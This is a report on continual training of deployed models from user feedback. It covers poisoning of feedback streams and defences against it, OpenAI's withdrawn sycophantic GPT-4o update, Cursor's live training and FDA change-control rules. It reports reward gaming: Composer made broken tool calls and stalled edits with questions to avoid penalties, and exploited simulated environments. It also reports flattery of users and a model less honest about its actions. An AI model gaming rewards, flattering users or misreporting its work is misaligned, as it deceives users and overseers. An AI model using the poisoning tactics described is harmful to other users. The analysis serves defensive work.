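When the learning rate fell quickly, Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks concentrated on the start of the stream because the model took its largest steps there. Attackers would have another opportunity mid-stream if Adam's second-moment estimates shrank, because a planted example could then have a larger effect on the weights it updated.

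An outside attacker would struggle to time the attack, because users can't see the optimizer state. Targeting an obscure subject might be easier, since the weights for rare topics are the most likely to have gone a long time with little training signal, and few honest ratings would counter the planted ones.

A running reward scale might be a more practical target, because an attacker could narrow it by sending a long series of approvals before a single rejection. A fixed scale would prevent this.

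Scarce honest feedback also helps an attacker in a way that doesn't depend on any quirk of the optimizer. Suppose honest users normally supply 990 ratings a week and an attacker supplies 10, or 1% of the data. If honest users supply only 10 ratings during a holiday week, the attacker's 10 make up half. An operator who trains every week, however little feedback has come in, gives the attacker a much better opportunity that week than one who waits for a full batch of 1,000.

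### Limiting what one user can contribute

Limiting how many votes each user can contribute seems an obvious response to Hillel and colleagues' results, but none of these studies tests such a limit. If an attack needs 100 votes and the trainer accepts at most five from each user, the attacker needs 20 accounts. Wang and Feizi warn that one attacker may pose as many users, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

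A per-user limit makes little sense for a personal adapter, since one user supplies all its feedback. Keeping the adapter separate at least confines the damage to that user. Other users are at risk again if the operator later combines feedback from many personal assistants to train a shared model.

Filtering individual examples is another option. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyses several filters for simple classifiers. One accepts any example whose input values aren't too large. The paper proves that this defence is weak, because the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision they want, so getting a hundred times closer to a target model takes only a fixed number of extra examples.

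A filter called Slab did better. It draws a line between the average examples of the two classes and rejects a new example that lies too far from its own class's average along that line. Slab needs clean data to calculate those averages, and filters generally worked best when the two classes were easy to tell apart. A false but plausible answer from a language model may not look unusual, so it is unclear how well such filters would work for language models.

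### Using timestamps and delay

Wang and Feizi's defence trains a separate model on the data that arrives each month, and the latest 24 models vote on every prediction. An attacker who started eight months ago can affect at most eight votes, however many examples they plant. If all 24 models would otherwise agree, even 11 poisoned votes would be outnumbered by the 13 clean ones.

They tested this on about 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models sorted into 41 categories. For a sizable share of the headlines, the correct prediction was provably safe from attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. Overall accuracy was only slightly below the 54.1% of a single model trained on the latest month.

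Voting is harder to apply to an assistant that writes free text, because 24 models rarely produce the same sentence. Sparse feedback is also a problem, because a month with two ratings counts as much in the vote as a month with 2,000. A quiet month can't dominate the result, but an attacker needs only a few ratings to control its vote.

An operator could also delay training on new feedback. Wang and Feizi suggest that the extra time would let detection methods examine more data, although they don't test this. A delay alone doesn't remove any poison, and it can make the model outdated. In Wang and Feizi's tests, training on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month reduced accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%. For reinforcement learning, a delay also makes the examples less on-policy.

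Records of who supplied each example, and when, are more reliably useful after an attack, when the operator can use them to remove every contribution from a suspicious account and retrain from a model version saved before the first contribution.

### Guaranteeing a limit on the damage

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate how much harm an attacker could do while watching the model and reacting to every update. In their setting, each new example has a fixed probability of being poisoned. Let θ be the current parameters, θ′ the parameters after the next update, and V any function that assigns a number to each possible set of parameters. The long-run average loss can't exceed the largest possible value of

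loss(θ) + expected V(θ′) − V(θ)

over all parameters and all poisoned examples that the attacker is allowed to use. Over many updates, the increases and decreases in V cancel out, which leaves only the loss. The limit covers the worst possible choice at every step, so it holds for an attacker who plans ahead. The difficulty lies in finding a V that makes the limit low enough to be useful.

Bose and colleagues calculated these limits for linear classifiers and used them to choose learning rates and other settings. With 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, none of the attacks they tried on image classifiers exceeded the calculated limit. They also applied the method to a simple reward model that scored how helpful a language model's answers were, and found that a poor choice of settings made it vulnerable. They left deep networks to future work.

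Assuming a fixed probability of poisoning is a weakness when feedback is sparse. A guarantee for 1% poisoned data would not cover the holiday week, when half the ratings came from the attacker. An operator relying on such a guarantee would have to stop training whenever honest feedback fell too low.

### Testing for the planted behaviour

A release gate that tests only general ability can miss an attack. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment with direct access to the training data, the model came to choose the false claims almost every time, but its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The new version would have passed a gate based on that test. Pang's prepared model would also have passed an accuracy test until the final batch.

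The gate therefore needs test questions, kept out of the training data, about behaviours an attacker might want. Insecure code is a good behaviour to test for because a program can check for many known weaknesses. False facts are harder to test for because nobody can list them all in advance. An operator could instead look at which subjects appear in the new feedback, ask the old and new versions of the model about them, and have a person review any answers that changed.

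The operator could also check for the kind of attack Pang studied by training a copy of the model on a few ordinary batches before release. A large drop in the copy's accuracy would show that the weights had become too sensitive. This test might miss a weakness that only one particular batch exposes, and it adds several training steps to every release.

Low volume makes manual checks more practical. A person could read every answer in one of the student's small batches, whereas Cursor gets too much user feedback for someone to read it all. But a single vote for a plausible answer may look innocent, so the reviewer also needs to see the same user's earlier votes.

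## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Even honest feedback can mislead a model if many users share the same bias. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' ratings. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI described the episode in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared just after the rollback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with a fuller account. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.

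OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. This reduced the problem quickly because it required no change to the weights. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

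VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had praised almost any idea and supported delusions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", to which ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". The investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Neither of OpenAI's posts includes a measure of how sycophantic the update was, so the size of this failure is hard to compare with that of the others.

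About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback, and OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to reverse the update. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, could release 24 versions in that time.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in maths, science and coding, so the company kept GG and adjusted its system prompt. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that such adjustments have less effect than further training.

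A gate that compared the April update only with GG would have missed any sycophancy GG already had. The choice of version mattered because people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Several versions were in service during the months their investigation covers, so the cases can't be attributed to the April update alone.

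### How the rewards combined

OpenAI trains updates like this one by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. Some rewards reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model.

In the April update, OpenAI changed how it used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

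In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid and one flattering answer. The candid answer scores 0.80 on the main reward and the flattering one scores 0.75. On a second reward, based on ratings, they score 0.50 and 0.90. The trainer multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results.

| Weight of main reward | Weight of ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
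|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.740 | 0.780 |

The preferred answer changes once the weight on the ratings exceeds about 11%. A small weight is enough because the two answers differ by 0.40 in the ratings and by only 0.05 in the main reward.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose engineers test the ratings at a weight of 10% and separately test another new reward, which favours flattery just as much, at the same weight. The candid answer scores higher in both tests. When the engineers combine the two changes, the main reward's weight falls to 80% and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.74.

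If the trainer normalises rewards, a narrow margin between the two answers does little to limit how strongly training favours one over the other. With only these two answers in a group, GRPO would give the higher-scoring one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whether the margin was 0.005 or 0.04. A small change in the reward weights could therefore switch training from favouring candour to favouring flattery just as strongly. OpenAI has not disclosed its reward weights or said whether it normalises rewards in this way.

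*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the general problem mathematically. To a first approximation, training makes a model agree with users more often if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than other answers. In the paper's computational experiments, such gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the last row of the table, subtracting 0.04 from the flattering answer's score would remove its lead. Using such a penalty requires a reliable way to recognise unjustified agreement, since users are often right.

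The ratings' contribution in April is less certain. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its second post, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes and called this an early assessment. It also said that memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from past conversations, sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post describes retraining the model without one of the changes, which would have helped separate their effects.

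It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the second post, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using ratings in training for the first time after collecting them for years. But the first post describes ratings as a normal part of training, so the new element may have been the separate reward.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the trainer correctly followed a badly balanced reward, and limiting the size of each step would only have delayed the result. This differs from an overreaction after a period with little feedback. ChatGPT was not learning from its users hour by hour. The change came in a single large update, and OpenAI counted only five major updates in GPT-4o's first year. Nothing the company has published suggests that feedback had become scarce beforehand or that the optimizer state played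 any part.

### Why the release gate let it through

The update went through several checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
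| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions from using the model | Some experts felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Positive |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | None |

The offline tests covered personality, but OpenAI concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse rather than flattery of users with bad ideas. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their tests were not yet part of the release decision. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so such a test was technically feasible.

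An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in OpenAI's A/B test, users preferred the answers of the April candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the test relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward. Suppose the ratings reward in the invented example equals the share of raters who approve of an answer. A model that switched from candid to flattering answers would then raise its approval rate from 50% to 90%, and would pass the A/B test because of the flattery that the test was supposed to catch.

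Recruiting more users would not have solved this problem, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that most users share. A longer test might have helped, because people can tire of compliments that pleased them at first. OpenAI acknowledged in its first post that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Such changes may explain why an update that did well in the A/B test drew immediate complaints after release, although the people who complained publicly may have had different tastes from those in the test.

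The experts' impressions were the only evidence against the update, and accounts differ on how specific those impressions were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive metrics more weight than the experts' doubts and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, and Willison considered it the biggest mistake of the episode.

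A tester's vague unease can justify a short delay for a more specific test, but letting any such unease stop a release would probably block many good updates. In this case, staff could have given the old and new versions a few hundred bad ideas and compared how often each praised them, without needing any user ratings.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first post had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

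Experts told Fortune (2025) that small fixes would not be enough and that developers would have to change how they train models. OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On a sycophancy test with fixed prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

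These improvements are large, but they are relative to the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI also does not say whether it scored answers with the same method in training and in the tests. If it did, part of the gain could come from answers that suit that method.

OpenAI later addressed related behaviour in an October 2025 update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. How often users came back had been one of the measures in HH's favour.

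OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer check that does not depend on whether users like an answer. It takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the candidate model write a new one. Another model then checks the new responses for undesirable behaviour. The typical forecast of how common a behaviour would be after release was off by a factor of 1.5. The check can't reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, but widespread flattery would be far more common than that.

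A pre-release check must still measure the right behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracked 20 categories, none of them called sycophancy. The closest were reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast that the rate of encouraging emotional reliance would fall from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000 responses, but it rose to 32.1 after release. The method correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes across several releases, so this error was unusually bad, but it concerned one of the behaviours most relevant to the April failure.

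By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing detailed safety results even for an incremental ChatGPT update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable responses in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with the new default model for paying users. OpenAI released the model anyway because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would monitor the model and investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable results from users than to a warning from another check. This time the user test measured the harmful behaviour directly, which makes the decision easier to defend. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a small test could still miss an increase.

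The clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now block its release came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the company did so because the model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. In May 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Cancelling Astra was simpler than withdrawing the GPT-4o update because the public had not started using Astra.

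## Cursor's coding models, updated every few hours

Cursor changes its models far more often than OpenAI changed GPT-4o, so it has only hours to find out whether each new version is worse than the last. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. Cursor's engineers described its two live training systems before the name change.

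### When Tab should show nothing

Tab, the code-completion model, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code so far doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit, so even a perfect model would sometimes have to show nothing.

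A separate filter can decide whether to show a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, scored each request with a small model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab to make this decision, so that the decision could draw on everything the model had learned about code.

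Suppose a suggestion should appear only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

| Chance of acceptance | Average reward for showing the suggestion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
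| 10% | −0.15 | Show nothing |
| 25% | 0 | Either |
| 40% | 0.15 | Show it |
| 90% | 0.65 | Show it |

For a threshold of 50%, the reward would be 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one. If rejections carried no penalty, making a suggestion would never score worse than showing nothing, and training would make Tab interrupt constantly. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

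The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit came from removing ones they would have rejected. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30%.

When Tab shows no suggestion, however, users have nothing to accept or reject, so the model can cause its own periods without feedback. Suppose 20,000 requests in a little-used programming language arrive between updates. If Tab makes a suggestion on one in 1,000 of them, Cursor gets 20 reactions to train on. If Tab stops making suggestions completely, Cursor gets none and has no way to discover that the model has become good enough to help.

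### Why Cursor wants fresh feedback

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a method that lets the model vary its choices at random and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The calculation is

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log π)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the choice it made. The formula is exact only with on-policy data, so every update makes the existing logs out of date.

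Suppose the old version showed a certain poor suggestion in 80% of cases and the new one shows it in 20%. The old logs contain four times as many rejections as the new version would receive. Training on them again would keep penalising a suggestion that the model now makes much less often, and could suppress it even where it is useful. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to avoid old data when they train Composer, Cursor's larger model.

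Cursor has to deploy each new version to collect fresh reactions from users. If Tab's 400 million daily requests arrive evenly, 25 to 33 million arrive during a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor doesn't say how many of them it uses in each update.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is an agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and searches a codebase. The second generation has about a trillion weights, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Most of its training is in simulated coding environments, where a program can check the work. Simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person giving the agent instructions, so Cursor also trains on real sessions. Real sessions also avoid a problem that Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, describes in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The model can sometimes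 recognise a simulated environment and then tries tricks to earn more reward there.

The live cycle starts when software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens from these sessions and turn the responses into rewards. The trainer then uses the rewards to update all the model's weights. Next, Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's engineers. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the version to users who let the editor choose their model. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows about 34 releases a week.

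CursorBench is a demanding check on updates because its requests are short and the solutions are large. The median request is 390 characters long, and the median solution changes 181 lines. During training, Cursor runs tests like this on a fixed copy of its production software, so the model behaves as it would for users. Small declines are still hard to detect. If the benchmark had 500 tasks and the model attempted each once, a score of 61% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Cursor reduces this noise by running the benchmark several times.

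Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests with real users. The improved model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures may also overlap with the reward, as in the A/B test that favoured OpenAI's sycophantic update. Edits would also stay in the code more often if the model attempted only safe ones.

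### What large batches can and cannot average out

Even with fresh data, Jackson and colleagues need large batches because user reactions are noisy. The A/B results give an idea of how large. If 10% of requests used to draw a dissatisfied follow-up, and the reported fall of 3.13% is relative, the new rate would be 9.69%. With 1,000 requests per version, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points, about four times the difference itself. The difference would reach two standard errors at around 73,000 requests per version.

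Billions of tokens may contain fewer reactions than the number suggests. At 100,000 tokens per session, 5 billion tokens come from 50,000 sessions.

A large batch also limits the damage from any one mistake. A misread "thanks" is 6% of a batch of 16 but 0.001% of a batch of 100,000. An attacker's 100 votes would be only 0.1% of the larger batch, although they could still be the only votes on an obscure software library.

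These batches make the optimizer less likely to cause trouble. If Composer takes one step per release, 10,000 quiet steps would span almost six years. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* names Adam as the optimizer for reinforcement learning in simulation but doesn't give its decay rates or ε. Neither post names the optimizer for the live systems. The choice of optimizer could matter more with less traffic. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Adam was unsuitable for adapting step sizes in a simple continual-learning problem.

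In simulation, Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, to avoid the problem that made Wang's household agents collapse.

Averaging doesn't help if the same error occurs throughout the batch. Both of the failures that Cursor reports were of this kind.

### Two gaps that became incentives

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of these calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

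Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1:

| Chance of success | Average reward for a valid attempt | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |

When a valid attempt had less than a 50% chance of success, a broken call had the higher expected reward. Examples with broken calls were discarded, so training couldn't reinforce those calls directly. They probably became more common because each penalty made valid attempts at hard tasks less likely, which left more probability for everything else, and broken calls were never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by including them as negative examples, which makes a valid attempt at least as good as a broken call at any chance of success.

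Composer's reward of zero for a broken call works just like Tab's reward of zero for showing nothing. Cursor chose the zero in Tab because programmers often want no suggestion, but the zero in Composer was an accident, and the user got a failed command.

Discarding unclear feedback is a sensible safeguard, but it needs care if the model can influence what the trainer discards. The student's assistant from the first section has this weakness. If the judge scores unclear feedback as 0 and the trainer drops it, answers too vague to provoke a complaint also go unpenalized. Kongsilp's nightly trainer was less exposed because it only imitated apparent successes and gave no penalties.

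The second failure was more gradual. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to put off edits never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

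Cursor doesn't explain the quirk. One reward that would have this effect gives 0 for an edit the user keeps and −1 for one the user removes. Asking a question would then be better than making any edit the user might remove, however many questions the model already asks. Tab's reward avoids this by giving 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, so some risks are worth taking.

Cursor found the problem by monitoring the editing rate, and changed the reward to stabilise it. A release gate that compared each version only with the previous one could miss such a trend, as it could the slow decline of Kongsilp's agents. If each version edited 1% less often than the one before, the editing rate would fall by 29% in a week of releases every five hours. Cursor has since described more specific tests for Composer 2. One measures how the model handles ambiguous requests. Another checks whether it leaves code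 alone when a user only asks a question, which would catch too much editing but not too little.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models are more likely to be caught using such tricks in live training than in simulation. A simulated test just records a higher score, whereas real users object when they don't get what they need, so each trick becomes a bug report. This is partly convincing. In simulated tasks, Composer 2.5 found ways to recover deleted code, once by decompiling Java files, and Cursor had to use monitoring agents to find out. But a user's complaint helps only if it affects the reward. In the first failure, the trainer threw away the examples users had reason to complain about, and in the second, engineers had to notice a falling statistic.

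### Longer tasks, fewer reactions

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect users to return every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

If 20,000 users each react once an hour, a five-hour cycle collects 100,000 reactions. If they each react only once every five hours, the cycle collects 20,000, and the random error in the average is 2.2 times as large. Cursor could wait 25 hours to collect as many reactions as before. If it kept the five-hour cycle, the noise in each reaction would have to fall to 45% of its old level for the average to be equally precise.

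Delay also makes the data less on-policy. If Cursor releases a new version every five hours, one or two will come out between the start of an eight-hour task and the user's feedback. In simulated training, Cursor reduces this problem by loading new weights mid-task, so at least the later steps come from a recent version.

A single reward for a long task gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls, which has almost no effect on the final reward. To address this, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, for that step only, to give similar probabilities without the hint. The model learns more from each task this way, but the method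 needs some way to identify the mistake and supply a correct hint.

Another option is to use a judge model in place of scarce expert feedback and keep the judge up to date. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) has an expert model grade new answers from the latest version of the model being trained at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred steps, and retrains a cheaper judge on those grades. The expert was another model, so the experiment didn't test how well this works with busy human experts.

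Cursor is also considering model versions for particular organisations, which would bring back the problem of small batches. A customer with a thousandth of the traffic would take about seven months to supply as much data as all users now supply in five hours.

### Other systems that learn from use

Few companies describe live training in as much detail as Cursor. RLinf, a team that develops reinforcement-learning software, built an open version of Cursor's method for training Tab. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an editor plugin that reports a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within ten seconds. Since each request gets only one answer, the trainer uses a simplified version of PPO instead of GRPO. The team relies on PPO's clipping and a low learning rate of 0.000002 to prevent collapse.

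RLinf did not have enough real users, so a language model supplied the feedback. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 on test problems, while a 32-billion-weight model from the same family scored 6.5. A language model also graded the test, so some of the improvement may reflect the grading model's preferences. The team recommends starting with volunteers and releasing a new version more widely only if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate.

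*Interactive Training* (2025) describes a much smaller live system, a model that imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next screen. Its developers collected 746 recordings of people using it over 14 days, trained on them, and continually uploaded new versions to the public site. They show examples of better screens, but with so few recordings, one unusual user could have had a noticeable influence on the model.

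Airbnb makes small model updates to fix narrow faults within a day. *Airbnb's Same-Day Bug Fix Pipeline for Prod LLMs* (ByteByteGo, 2026) reports that the main obstacle had been measurement, because the team couldn't tell quickly whether a change had helped. The team had to make its evaluations more reliable before small updates became practical.

### Should deployed models keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues use Tab as evidence that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, where a model still receives a reward after release and its environment is too complex to master beforehand. A coding assistant has to keep learning, unlike a program that has solved checkers, because libraries, users' habits and developers' goals change, new kinds of code appear, and its own suggestions affect what programmers write next. In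 their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller failed as friction increased, while one that kept learning continued to work.

Khurram Javed and reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton similarly argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating.

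The best commercial evidence comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with riders using an algorithm that learned from the outcomes of its matches in real time. Behdin and colleagues report that drivers completed millions of extra rides a year and that annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft first alternated between the old and new algorithms to measure the difference, and its engineers admitted that an algorithm that can update itself is difficult to trust.

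Behdin and colleagues accept that ordinary retraining can adapt a model, but object that people then decide when and how it changes. Human control seems to have helped Composer, since people noticed that the reward was wrong and rewrote it. Cursor's experience supports frequent, supervised retraining more than it supports leaving a model to manage its own learning.

A more serious objection is that rewards after release may be sparse, delayed or misleading. Behdin and colleagues concede this and limit their case to signals that developers can trust. Composer's failures show that this condition is stricter than it sounds, because the reactions were plentiful and mostly honest, but the rules for turning them into rewards still had gaps. Even a clear reaction may justify only a limited change. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes that one reply can imply several changes, each suited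 to different conditions. For example, a programmer who deletes the comments from a throwaway script may want them in a shared library.

The remaining dispute is about safety. Developers can test a fixed model thoroughly and list its faults before release, but nobody can examine 34 versions a week by hand. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as its surroundings change. They advise operators to monitor continually, keep a fallback model ready, and deliberately disturb the rewards during development to see how the system reacts. This advice is reasonable for code completion, where a programmer sees each suggestion and can reject it, but less persuasive where users can't see or can't undo an error.

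## Rules for medical and high-risk systems that change after approval

A patient in intensive care can't check the software that decides whether to sound an alarm, so regulators review such software before hospitals use it. Their approval normally covers one version. Once the manufacturer retrains the model, the evidence behind the approval applies to software the hospital no longer runs. But fully reviewing every update would make frequent improvement impractical.

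One solution is never to change the model. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the US market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes along with the device itself. The agency proposed this in 2019, and Congress explicitly authorised it in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan can release the updates the plan covers without submitting another application.

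The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed beforehand, and release it. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Requiring a combined assessment is sensible because OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial alone.

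The guidance is not binding, but the authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could then seize the product or seek an injunction.

When FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, it kept the three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart and example scenarios like those in the earlier version. In September 2026, *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, by the medical insurer Medmarc (2026), still treated the 2025 version as final. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

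Other countries are adopting the idea. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for such plans in August 2026. According to Medmarc, the principles apply to medical software in general and assume that its intended use stays the same.

### Automatic updates and site-specific versions

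The FDA's 2024 guidance covers updates that software makes without human involvement, which the agency also calls "continuous learning". A manufacturer's plan for changes should state which updates are automatic and how often they will happen, from once a year or less to continuously. The agency says only that it will consider plans that include automatic updates. It notes that these plans are more complex, suggests limiting what the updates can change, and recommends that manufacturers discuss the plans with the agency before applying.

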